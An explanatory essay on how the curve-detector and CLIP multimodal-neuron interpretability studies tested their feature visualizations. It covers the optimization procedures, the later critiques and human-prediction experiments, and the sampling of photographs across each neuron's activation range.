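# How the curve-detector and CLIP multimodal-neuron studies checked their feature visualizations

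## What the two studies claimed and what would count as support

Feature visualization is a method for studying what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to. A computer adjusts an image step by step until one chosen part of the network responds strongly to it, and researchers then infer from the image what that part detects. If the image shows an arc, the natural guess is that the part detects arcs. Such guesses can be wrong in several ways, and researchers at the AI company OpenAI put unusual effort into checking them in two studies. The 2020 study examined neurons in a network called InceptionV1 that appear to detect curves. The 2021 study examined neurons in a network called CLIP that appear to respond to a single subject, such as a famous person, whether the image contains a photograph, a drawing or the written name.

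### The two networks

Both studies examined convolutional networks. Such a network takes in an image as a grid of pixel colour values and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the grid it receives into a new one by running the same small calculations at every position. A neuron (also called a "unit" or "channel") is one of these calculations, repeated across the whole image, and its activation at a given position is the number it produces there. A neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero.

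The calculation is a weighted sum. If $a_c(p)$ is the activation of neuron $c$ at position $p$ in one layer, then neuron $k$ in the next layer computes

$$z_k(p) = b_k + \sum_c \sum_d w_{k,c}(d)\, a_c(p+d), \qquad a_k(p) = \max(0,\, z_k(p)).$$

Here $d$ runs over a small window around $p$, for instance five positions by five. Activity in neuron $c$ at each position pushes neuron $k$ up if the weight $w_{k,c}(d)$ is positive and down if it is negative. The term $b_k$ is a constant. The sum $z_k(p)$ is called the pre-activation, and the final step, which replaces negative values with zero, is called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Training repeatedly adjusts the weights and constants in whatever direction reduces the network's errors on its task. Nobody chooses what neuron $k$ will detect, so researchers have to find that out afterwards.

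InceptionV1 was built to sort photographs. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the network, which the team entered in a competition as GoogLeNet. It has 22 layers with weights, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and outputs a score for each of 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some categories are as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, but none is "curve". The curve neurons are in a fairly early layer, mixed3b, which Szegedy and colleagues list as having 28 by 28 positions and 480 channels, so the study concerned ten neurons out of 480. Researchers refer to a neuron by layer and number, so 3b:379 is channel 379 of mixed3b.

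In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of an image and its accompanying text, or caption, from the internet. They trained two networks together, one for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers). Training pushes the vectors of a matching pair to point in similar directions and those of a mismatched pair to point in different ones. A batch of $N$ pairs contains $N$ matches and $N^2 - N$ mismatches, so CLIP's batch size of 32,768 gives more than a billion mismatches per training step. Anything in an image that helps identify the right caption is useful for this matching task, and internet captions often mention celebrities, places, holidays and brands.

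In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) concentrated on RN50x4, a mid-sized version of CLIP. The image network in RN50x4 follows a standard convolutional design, ResNet-50, scaled up to use roughly four times the computation. They studied only this network, not the one that processes captions, so when they report that a neuron responds to text, they mean that it responds to an image of a word.

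### Curves in one network, subjects in the other

The curve claim is fairly narrow. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that laid out the research programme behind the curve-detector study, described units in mixed3b that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each unit responds to curves near its own orientation. The definition excludes units for straight lines or sharp corners, and units that combine curves into something else, such as a circle, a spiral or an S-shape.

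The choice to study ten curve neurons had to do with a dispute over what vision networks detect. Researchers broadly agreed that the first layers contain edge detectors. Many doubted reports of ear, car and face detectors in later layers, and suspected that networks relied on texture or on patterns too faint for people to notice. Olah and colleagues attributed part of the dispute to a lack of clear language for distinguishing an object detector from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". Curves lie between the accepted cases and the disputed ones. They are also easy to draw to specification, and mixed3b is close enough to the input that a person can, with patience, trace the calculation back to the pixels.

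The CLIP claim was modeled on a 2005 neuroscience report of neurons in the human brain that responded to one particular person. The best known responded to photographs and sketches of Halle Berry and to her written name. OpenAI's announcement of the CLIP findings compared this with a "Spider-Man" neuron in CLIP that responds to an image of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character, in costume or drawn. "Multimodal" here means responding to a subject across these different forms. For contrast, Goh and colleagues presented a neuron from InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text.

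"One subject" has to be read loosely, because the CLIP neurons also fire, more weakly, for things associated with the subject. For example, a Barack Obama neuron fires for Michelle Obama, and a "morning" neuron fires for pictures of breakfast. Goh and colleagues preferred to think of the neurons as something like visual topics. That description is probably accurate, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because a sympathetic observer can count almost any odd image that excites the neuron as "associated". The claim about curve neurons is easier to refute, because association wouldn't explain why one fired for an unrelated image.

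### Four claims inside "detects curves"

"Curve Detectors" notes that people who argued over whether a neuron detects curves were often arguing over different claims, and it separates four of them.

Causality is the claim that the curve itself makes the neuron fire, rather than something that often appears alongside curves in photographs. Generality is the claim that the neuron responds to a wide variety of curves, across a range of radii and more or less regardless of colour, brightness and texture. Purity is the claim that the neuron has no meaningful second function. The family claim is that the ten neurons together cover every orientation a curve can have.

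A neuron can satisfy one of these claims and fail others. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 for a blank white image and 40 when a dark arc is drawn on it. It outputs 0 for the same arc in white on black, and 38 for a close-up of a brick wall with no arc. The causal claim holds for dark arcs, because drawing the arc changed nothing else in the image and so must have caused the jump from 0 to 40. Generality fails because the neuron doesn't respond when the colours are swapped, and purity fails because it responds to bricks. Measurements on this neuron alone can't decide the family claim, which would require looking for neighbours that respond to arcs at other angles. A feature visualization of this neuron could well show only a dark arc, which would reveal neither the generality failure nor the purity failure.

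Purity is the hardest of the four claims to support. One clean experiment can establish that arcs make a neuron fire, but purity requires that no image without the feature does so, and no finite search of the possible images can establish that. The claim also depends on how a curve is defined. Curve neurons respond weakly to edges and angles, which the curve researchers considered a natural by-product of the way the network detects curves. A sceptic could object that they are broadening the definition of a curve to fit the neuron.

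Causality in this sense means that the image affects the neuron. None of the four curve claims covers whether the neuron affects the network's answer, so a neuron could satisfy all four and contribute nothing to telling a husky from an Eskimo dog. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that information can be present inside a network without later calculations using it. It adds that even when disabling a component changes the output, the change may fit several accounts of what the component was doing.

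Goh and colleagues did not arrange their CLIP findings under these four headings, so the headings need some adjustment. Generality becomes the main claim, because multimodal neurons are interesting for responding across photographs, drawings and words. Purity has to allow for responses to associated concepts. "Family" now means a group of neurons that the researchers sorted by hand, such as those for people, emotions or regions of the world, and there is no equivalent of the 360 degrees of orientation for checking that such a group is complete.

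### The seven arguments of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that the mixed3b neurons detect curves. The last three rely on circuits, by which they mean sets of neurons and the weights that connect them.

| Argument | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images that a computer optimizes to make the neuron fire reliably come out as curves. |
| Dataset examples | The ImageNet photographs that make it fire strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. |
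| Synthetic examples | It responds as expected to drawn curves of many kinds, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one curve neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts. |
| Feature implementation | Researchers can read a method for detecting curves off the weights that lead into the neuron. |
| Feature use | Later neurons that draw on it respond to shapes made of curves, such as circles and spirals. |
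| Handwritten circuits | Researchers set all the weights by hand, from their understanding of the method, and get neurons that behave much like the originals. |

These methods also apply to features other than curves. Photographs, drawn stimuli and tuning curves (plots of response against a property such as orientation) have long been used to study animal vision, and Olah and colleagues presented the list as a general toolkit. They expected the circuit-based arguments to extend easily to more abstract neurons, but expected drawing suitable test images to become laborious. The hand-built network appeared in a follow-up paper, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021).

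The arguments support different claims. In the curve-detector study, the researchers relied on feature visualization and attribution to support the causality claim. Attribution divides a neuron's response among the earlier neurons that produced it. They considered the drawn curves their best evidence for generality. For purity, they relied mostly on photographs that one of them had sorted by hand at many levels of activation, with attribution as a supplement. They supported the family claim by rotating images.

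Olah and colleagues also conceded that their seven arguments "don't fully exclude the possibility of some rare secondary case" in which a curve neuron fires for something else. They took the arguments to establish that curves cause the neurons to fire, that each neuron prefers its own orientation, and that any other stimulus is either rare or has a weaker effect. This is a weaker claim than purity. "Rare" also implicitly means rare in ImageNet, the source of the photographs, and a stimulus that hardly occurs there might be common in another collection of images.

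### Why independent checks count for more

The curve researchers reasoned that if all their methods of studying a neuron lead to the same conclusion, they are unlikely to have missed anything big. The strength of this argument depends on whether the methods can fail independently.

Suppose, for illustration, that a check gives a favourable result 90% of the time when the claim about a neuron is true and 30% of the time when it is false. A favourable result then multiplies the odds on the claim by three, so even odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. A second favourable result from a check with the same error rates raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, if its errors are independent of the first check's. If the second check errs exactly when the first does, its result adds no information and the odds stay at 3 to 1. Seven favourable checks would raise the odds above 2,000 to 1 if their errors were independent,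 but only to 3 to 1 if a shared flaw made them all err together.

Feature visualization and dataset examples complement each other fairly well because they have different weaknesses. Everything in an optimized image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the image points to a cause, but it may not resemble the network's ordinary inputs. Photographs from the dataset show what the neuron responds to in practice and can reveal a second kind of stimulus, but each contains many things, any of which might be responsible. For example, InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55 responds to photographs of cat faces and the fronts of cars. The photographs alone can't rule out that it detects some shared detail, perhaps a resemblance between headlights and eyes. The visualizations show whiskers and fur as well as shiny bodywork, and Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that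 it responds to several unrelated things.

The circuit-based arguments are not fully independent of the feature visualizations. To interpret a weight between two neurons, a researcher has to know what the earlier neuron detects, and the OpenAI group had worked that out partly from feature visualizations and photographs. If the visualizations systematically misled the group, its interpretation of the weights would contain the same error. The six people who wrote *Zoom In* also wrote the curve-detector study, and all six worked on the CLIP study, so a habit of seeing a theme where there is none could have affected all three papers. Hu and colleagues put a related warning first among their principles, which is that before drawing any inference, researchers should ask how much of the interpretation comes from the way they took the measurement.

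All seven arguments assume that the single neuron is the right thing to study. Hu and colleagues would treat this as a hypothesis, and some evidence suggests that it holds only in part. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often recognize a photograph of San Francisco, yet its researchers found no San Francisco neuron and suspected that the network stores the information across many neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes interpretable features in InceptionV1 that draw most heavily on neurons that look muddled when examined alone. This evidence does not refute the claims about the ten curve neurons, but it means that a complete account of those ten would not fully explain how InceptionV1 handles curves.

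### How much each study examined

The curve researchers expected to spend a week on their ten neurons but spent months. Goh and colleagues had many more neurons to study, about 2,560 in the final convolutional layer of RN50x4 alone, and could examine most of them only briefly. For their survey, they used each neuron's feature visualizations, the photographs that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as pictures.

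They also drew a sample of 50 neurons from the final convolutional layer and classed 76% of them as interpretable, 18% as polysemantic but with understandable parts, and 6% as not yet understood. In whole neurons that is 38, 9 and 3. They gave a 95% interval of 64% to 88% for the first figure, which is what the standard formula yields for a sample of this size:

$$0.76 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{50}} \approx 0.76 \pm 0.12.$$

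The interval accounts only for sampling error. If a person glancing at the images that most strongly activate a neuron tends to see one theme where closer study would find two, the true share of neurons with a single meaning could be well below 64%, and judging a larger sample in the same way would not reveal this.

The researchers studied a handful of neurons more closely. For three of them, one that responds to Donald Trump, one to mental illness and one to a region of Africa, they sorted more than 1,500 images in all by hand, across many levels of activation. The claims about these three neurons are therefore much better supported than the 76% figure, and the claims about the ten curve neurons are better supported still.

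Researchers have proposed feature visualization for auditing AI models, and a developer facing an audit may have something to hide. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) point out that anyone with access to a model could alter it to make its visualizations misleading. It is therefore unclear whether checks that worked on two honestly trained networks would expose the deception.

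## Making the visualization, and what the image alone can show

Readers of a claim about a neuron usually see its feature visualization first. A computer generates this image, so what it can show depends on the procedure used. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) described the version that critics later tested. Olah and Schubert went on to work on both the curve-detector and CLIP studies.

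### From noise to an arc

Feature visualization leaves the network's weights alone and changes the image. For every pixel, calculus gives the amount by which a slight change in colour would raise or lower the neuron's activation. These amounts together form the gradient, and the computer repeatedly adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \nabla_x A_k(x_t).$$

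Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $A_k(x_t)$ is the activation of neuron $k$ on that image, $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and $\eta$ is the step size. The starting image $x_0$ is random noise. A neuron has a separate activation at each position, so the experimenter must choose whether $A_k$ is the activation at one position or the average over all of them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the whole channel for most of their images, which is one reason such images often repeat a pattern across the frame.

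On its own, this procedure raises the activation but fills the image with fine-grained, meaningless patterns. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand why. Part of the cause seems to be that some layers skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, so the gradient reaches some pixels more strongly than others and leaves a checkerboard pattern on the image.

Researchers therefore constrain the image, and much of the work on feature visualization has been about how to do it. Some methods penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. This suppresses noise but also weakens real edges, which is awkward for anyone studying curves. Other methods move the image slightly before each step:

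$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \nabla_x A_k(T_t(x_t)),$$

where $T_t$ is a small random shift, rotation and rescaling. A pattern that depends on exact pixel alignment loses its effect when the image moves, while an arc mostly keeps it. For their own images, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps. At each one they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 2.5% or 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also had the computer adjust a set of overlapping waves instead of separate pixels, with fine and coarse waves scaled to equal energy. They could not tell whether this only speeds up the climb or also leads it to a different image.

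A stronger constraint is to train a second network on photographs and let it generate the image. These images look the most realistic, but it is unclear which parts come from the neuron and which from the second network.

The constraints alone probably don't explain why the curve neurons' images show arcs, since other neurons in InceptionV1 yield fur, balls and car bodies under the same sort of constraints. But the constraints do hide fine-grained patterns that make the neuron fire, which researchers discard because nothing like them occurs in ordinary images. A finished visualization therefore shows what makes the neuron fire strongly among fairly smooth images that still make it fire when shifted slightly, rather than among all possible images. Choosing when to stop also involves some taste. Geirhos and colleagues chose the number of steps for some of their images by eye, and noted that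 there is no principled way to choose it.

The curve neurons' visualizations also contain more than arcs. The two sides of each arc have opposite colours, which suggests that the neurons respond better when the colour changes across the boundary. Short lines also stick out at right angles to the arc, like the teeth of a comb. The curve researchers found this "combing" in many models, including some trained by other people on a different collection of photographs. They listed several possible explanations, with no clear favourite. Such lines may be common near curves in photographs because of things like spokes and clock markings, or the neurons may also help detect fur. The lines may simply add contrast, or combing may be a by-product of a convenient way to build a curve detector. Combing is easiest to notice in the visualizations, but they don't show which explanation is right.

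### Looking for other preferred inputs

One run of the procedure yields one image, and a neuron with two preferred inputs may show only one of them. To look for others, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized several images at once and rewarded them for being different. For each image, the computer takes the activations in a layer and calculates, for every pair of channels $i$ and $j$,

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p a_i(p)\, a_j(p).$$

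This number is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. The sum runs over all positions $p$, so the resulting table $G$ records which features occur together but not where. The idea comes from software that imitates artistic styles, where the same kind of table serves as a summary of a painting's style. The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of images $a$ and $b$:

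$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\, \lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}.$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}(G)$ is the table written as one long list. Each fraction is 1 if two tables are the same up to scale and 0 if no entry is nonzero in both. The computer maximizes this term together with the activations, so it favours images that all excite the neuron but look different from one another.

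The diversity term helped show that a neuron in layer mixed4a probably detects fur. The neuron's ordinary visualization contains two eyes and some downward curves, so a reader might well conclude that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves. Photographs that activated the neuron were broadly consistent with fur, and they included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

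The diversity term can also mislead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warned that the pressure to make the images differ can bring in unrelated things, such as eyes. It may also separate the images along unnatural lines. For a neuron that responds to balls, the ideal result would be a soccer ball in one image and a tennis ball in another, but the method did not separate them that cleanly.

Every time the curve researchers made a curve neuron fire as strongly as possible, with or without the diversity term, the resulting images showed curves. They regarded this as strong evidence that the neurons are not polysemantic in the usual sense of responding about equally to different kinds of input. The result is more convincing because the same technique produced images of cats, foxes and cars for neuron 4e:55.

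The words "about equally" matter, though. Suppose arcs can drive a neuron to an activation of 100 and fur can drive it only to 30. Switching one image from an arc to fur would lower the activation by 70. Unless the experimenter gives diversity a very large weight, the added diversity won't make up for that loss, and the computer will produce arcs in assorted colours and textures instead. So the result is evidence against a second input that rivals curves, but it is little evidence against a weaker one, and the purity claim needs other support.

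### Steering the image toward a theme in CLIP

The CLIP neurons are of interest mainly because they respond to several kinds of image, but ordinary feature visualization tends either to mix several kinds into one incoherent picture or to show only one. Goh and colleagues introduced faceted feature visualization, which lets the experimenter choose the kind of image to produce, such as faces, text, logos or buildings.

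The experimenter begins by collecting images of the theme. A computer then trains a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations in CLIP's lower layers, to tell those images from ordinary ones. Finally, the computer optimizes an image $x$ to maximize

$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big).$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $g$ is the part of the network that runs from the pixels to the layer with the probe, so $g(x)$ is the list of activations there.
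- $f$ is the part that runs from that layer to the neuron, so $f(g(x))$ is the neuron's activation. Ordinary visualization would maximize this alone.
- $\nabla f(g(x))$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to the activations in $g(x)$. It has one entry per activation, which gives the neuron's gain for a small increase in that activation.
- $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.
- $w$ is the list of the probe's weights, positive for activations that are typical of the theme and negative for those typical of ordinary images. Applying $w^T$ multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results.

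The formula is easier to understand written as a sum. Let $g_i$ be activation number $i$ in the earlier layer. The product $g_i\, \partial f/\partial g_i$ is roughly what that activation contributes to the neuron. If $f$ is close to linear around the current image, then $f(g)$ is a constant $c$ plus the sum of these contributions, and the whole objective becomes approximately

$$c + \sum_i (1 + w_i)\, g_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial g_i}.$$

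Contributions typical of the theme therefore count more, and those typical of other images count less. An earlier activation that has no effect on the neuron contributes nothing, whatever its weight.

Goh and colleagues found that a simpler objective, $f(g(x)) + w^T g(x)$, gave much worse images. They believe that the gradient works as a filter. For example, suppose the theme is faces and the probe gives a weight of 1 to both an "eye" activation and a "hat" activation, each currently equal to 3, while the neuron gains 2 for each unit of eye and nothing from hats. The simpler objective adds 3 for the eye and 3 for the hat, so optimization can raise the score by covering the image in hats. The filtered version multiplies these values by the neuron's gains, so it adds 6 for the eye and 0 for the hat.

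A face in a face-themed visualization shows very little about the neuron, because the experimenter chose the theme. The identity of the face can show much more. Goh and colleagues trained their face probe on two general collections of face photographs, so if the image resembles one particular politician, the likeness presumably comes from the neuron. The choice of themes also limits what the visualizations can reveal. The team drew its architecture, indoor and nature themes from a collection of scene photographs, and a neuron could respond to something none of the themes cover.

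The gallery of CLIP neurons shows each neuron using whichever image illustrated it best, ordinary or faceted, with a label that someone picked after looking at hundreds of stimuli. The labels may seem obviously right partly because of this selection. The gallery illustrates the researchers' conclusions well, but it is weak evidence that those conclusions are correct.

Goh and colleagues also had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models, and they could not identify why. The method's success on the mid-sized RN50x4 is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on bigger networks.

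### What kind of cause the image establishes

The curve researchers believed that feature visualization and attribution together "establish a causal link" between curves and firing, because running the neuron in reverse produces a curve. This is partly right, since the finished image as a whole does cause the neuron to fire.

The finished image contains contrasting colours and comb lines as well as an arc, and the visualization alone doesn't separate their effects. Making several diverse images helps, because an element that changes from one image to the next can't be essential. A cleaner test is to draw an arc without those colours and lines and see whether the neuron still fires.

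An optimized image may also reveal little about how a neuron responds to photographs. Imagine two neurons that both reach their maximum of 100 on the same image of an arc. In photographs, neuron A responds at 40 to the rims of plates and 0 to basketwork, while neuron B responds at 5 to the rims and 30 to basketwork. A perfect optimizer returns the same picture for both. An arc can make either neuron fire, but only A can reasonably be described as detecting arcs. Geirhos and colleagues proved more generally that the inputs giving a function's highest and lowest values reveal little about its other values unless one already knows a good deal about the function.

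In ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues observed that visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do. Explaining responses to photographs with these visualizations therefore means reasoning from activations that photographs may never reach. The curve researchers noted that a neuron might behave quite differently at less extreme activations, or respond weakly to a second class of images, so they turned to photographs. Their causal claim is best read as a claim that curves can make the neuron fire, which leaves open what usually does.

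### Whether visualizations and photographs activate the same neurons

Geirhos and colleagues also looked for signs that this problem occurs in practice, in an ordinary, unaltered InceptionV1. They published this check at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. They reasoned that a good visualization of "cat" should contain what the network relies on to recognize cats, so feeding it back into the network should activate many of the same neurons in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do.

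They tested last-layer units, each of which scores one ImageNet category, because nobody disputes what those units are for. They picked ten categories at random, made ten visualizations for each, and left out any photograph the network had misclassified. To compare two images at a given layer, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks each image's activations by size and measures how well the two rankings agree. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none beyond chance.

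A raw correlation is hard to interpret, so they set it against two benchmarks. Let $\rho_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between photographs of the same category, $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different categories, and $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ the average between photographs and visualizations of the same category. The normalized similarity is

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}.$$

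A value of 1 means that a layer's activations for the "cat" visualization are as similar to its activations for a photograph of a cat as those for another cat photograph are. A value of 0 means that they are only as similar as those for a photograph of an airplane or a pizza. If the two benchmarks were 0.40 and 0.10, a correlation of 0.13 for the visualizations would give $s = 0.1$. Geirhos and colleagues sampled the possible comparisons because they estimated that even the different-category comparisons would take 1,800 years to run in full.

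$s$ stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures followed the same pattern.

After a reviewer raised the question, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether visualizations activate the network in unusual ways just because they look odd, as any odd image might. They recalculated the benchmarks with two other sets of photographs, a newer version of ImageNet and a collection that shares no categories with ImageNet. In all but the last few layers, unfamiliar photographs of the same category still produced much more similar activations than visualizations and photographs did. So ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result, though the control can't rule out that visualizations are much stranger to the network than any of these photographs.

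The low scores mean less in the early layers than in the middle ones, because Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may use different edges and colours from a photograph. They expected agreement in the layers that respond to object parts and more complex things, but the method failed there too. Differences in layout may explain some of the low scores. The largest layer they compared has 802,816 activations, counting every channel at every position, so two images with the same features in different places can score poorly. Photographs tend to have their subject near the centre, while a visualization may repeat its pattern across the whole image. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much layout matters.

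Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is broader than their experiment, which tested one visualization method on the class units of one network and did not include curve detectors. A curve neuron in mixed3b has only a few layers beneath it, so an odd image has fewer ways to excite it than to excite a unit in the final layer. Someone could run a similar check on curve neurons by comparing how the layers below respond to the visualization and to photographs of curves at the right orientation, which would replace the photographs of a category. Without such a check, the result is a reason to be cautious about the curve neurons' visualizations, but it does not show that they are misleading.

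It probably matters more for the CLIP neurons, which are in the final convolutional layer, after most of the image network, although CLIP's different training makes the comparison uncertain. A visualization may correctly show something that excites one of these neurons and still be misleading about how a photograph excites it. Passing the check wouldn't rule this out, because similar activations in a layer can arise by different routes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore, not to confirm, and always alongside other methods.

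### Whether the images help people predict activations

A visualization that shows people what a neuron detects should also help them predict which photographs will make it fire. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 with the 2017 procedure in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In the main experiment, ten participants saw reference images for a channel, some that activated it very strongly and some very weakly. The reference images were either visualizations or photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly, so a guess would be right half the time.

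Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with visualizations and 92% with photographs. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any reference images they were close to chance, so visualizations clearly carry information. But Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them. When participants saw just one strongly activating image, they still did better with photographs (73%) than with visualizations (about 65%).

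In a further experiment with 23 participants, Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between laypeople and people who knew feature visualization or at least had experience with convolutional networks. Choosing channels with especially clear visualizations didn't help much either. Practice may still matter, because the curve researchers describe reading these images as a bit of a skill, and no participant had spent months studying ten neurons as they had.

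The comparison may also have favoured photographs, since participants had to make predictions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues answered that such methods are mostly meant to explain how a network behaves on natural images. That seems right if the goal is to learn what a neuron does in practice. But the test is less fair to the claim that visualizations are better at isolating causes, because participants could do well by noticing anything that usually accompanies the feature. The task was also easy by design, as the two photographs came from opposite extremes of activation. The 82% accuracy with visualizations is therefore closer to a best case than to what readers should expect for ordinary photographs.

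The same research group then tested the causal claim directly. Dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so photographs alone make it hard to tell which of the two excites a neuron. If visualizations show which one does, they should help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes the neuron's activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two copies of each. They placed a square patch on one copy where it reduced the activation most, and on the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

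They recruited 323 people online and showed them different kinds of reference images, or none. People who saw visualizations were right about 67% of the time, against 60% for those who saw no reference images. People who saw the other kinds, including photographs and a mixture of photographs and visualizations, scored 66% to 67%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained most visible gave 63%. Two of the researchers also took the test and beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 percentage points.

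This result counts against the view that visualizations reveal causes and photographs don't, but it isn't decisive. The patch measured 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the area of a 224-by-224 image, so it often hid much more than the feature in question. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed patch limits precision. Scores were low under every condition, which makes it hard for any method to stand out, and they rose when the two copies differed more in activation. The experiment does undermine the assumption that visualizations have a causal advantage because they look precise.

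Neither study reports separate results for the curve neurons, and the averages combine channels with very different results. Borowski and colleagues observed that images for the easy channels seemed to show clear shapes or parts of objects, while those for the hard channels were varied or showed patterns that matched no human concept. The curve neurons look more like the easy channels, so their visualizations may well be more useful than average.

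Geirhos and colleagues began to study how to tell in advance which neurons' visualizations to trust, using scores for 84 InceptionV1 units from a human experiment that Zimmermann and colleagues published in 2024. For each unit, they started with photographs that already activated it strongly and optimized them further, recording how sharply the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. People did somewhat better on units whose gradient turned less over the first few steps (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and the human score). But the researchers found no relationship between the human scores and how far the entire path strayed from a straight line. They called the evidence preliminary. Like the evidence from the 2020 and 2021 experiments, it comes from a network designed in 2014 and a visualization procedure published in 2017. Newer procedures might work better, and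 people might find CLIP's neurons easier or harder to interpret than InceptionV1's.

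## Checking photographs across the full range of activation

Researchers often show a feature visualization next to the few photographs that activate the neuron most. Both come from the very top of the neuron's range, so they can miss a second kind of image that activates it only moderately. The curve-detector researchers, like Goh and colleagues, therefore examined photographs from the whole range, including ones that didn't activate the neuron at all.

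### What the top few images leave out

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, estimated how much of a neuron's effect on the network comes from the photographs that activate it most. They set each neuron in a ResNet-50 network to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in the network's accuracy and loss (the penalty that training is meant to reduce) for each photograph in ImageNet's validation set. The 15 photographs that activated a neuron most made up 0.03% of the set and accounted for 0.258% of the total change, averaged over all neurons. The top 100 accounted for about 1.5%, and the top tenth of the set for 31%. A top photograph therefore mattered several times as much as a typical one, but most of a neuron's effect came from photographs outside the top 15.

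Oikarinen and Weng added up the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, so thousands of tiny, random changes count toward the total. The top photographs' true share may therefore be higher than these figures, but probably not high enough for 15 of them to be sufficient.

A label that fits a neuron's top images can fit less well at lower activations. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced a method for labelling neurons automatically, compared some of its labels with photographs drawn from each neuron's top 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The labels mostly fitted the top 0.1%, but the wider samples included quite different things. Some of this is unavoidable, because if one photograph in a thousand shows a lighthouse, at least 90% of the photographs in even a perfect lighthouse detector's top 1% will show something else. The interesting questions are whether those other photographs have anything in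 common and how strongly the neuron fires for them.

### Sampling by activation

Both studies used roughly the same procedure:

1. Run the network on a large collection of photographs and record the neuron's pre-activation for each one. For a curve neuron, "each one" means a crop, the patch of a photograph that can affect the neuron at a single position.
2. Divide the range from the most negative value to the most positive into bins of equal width. For 3b:379, each bin covered 100 units.
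3. Pick the same number of images at random from every bin.
4. Hide the activations from the person who will label the images.
5. Have that person sort the images into categories, then plot the share of each category in each bin.

The equal-width bins are needed because strong activations are rare. Above zero, activations roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which images become rarer by the same factor with each equal step up in activation. If every extra 100 units made them ten times rarer, then of 1,000 random images that activate the neuron, about 900 would be below 100 units and only about one would be above 300. Sampling by bin gives strong activations as many images as weak ones, but Goh and colleagues had to check millions of images to fill the most extreme bins.

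The procedure uses pre-activations because, after ReLU, an image that almost makes the neuron fire and one that strongly inhibits it would both have an activation of zero. Some later work leaves out the inhibited images. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, for example, sampled photographs from ten evenly spaced intervals between zero and the highest activation observed. This sampling can reveal a second kind of image that excites the neuron, but not what inhibits it.

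### What excites 3b:379

The curve-detector researchers did most of this checking on one of their ten neurons, 3b:379, because labelling by hand was slow. Its average pre-activation is about −200, and it fires in about 11% of cases.

*Curve Detectors* first arranged randomly chosen crops of photographs in a grid by how strongly they activated a curve-detecting neuron. The crops with the strongest activations contained curves much like the one in the feature visualization. Those with weakly positive activations had imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Crops with activations near zero mostly had straight lines or no arcs, though some had curves about 45 degrees off the preferred orientation. The crops with the most negative activations contained curves more than 45 degrees off. A clear curve at the wrong angle therefore inhibits the neuron more than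 a crop with no curve does, so the neuron doesn't respond to curviness in general.

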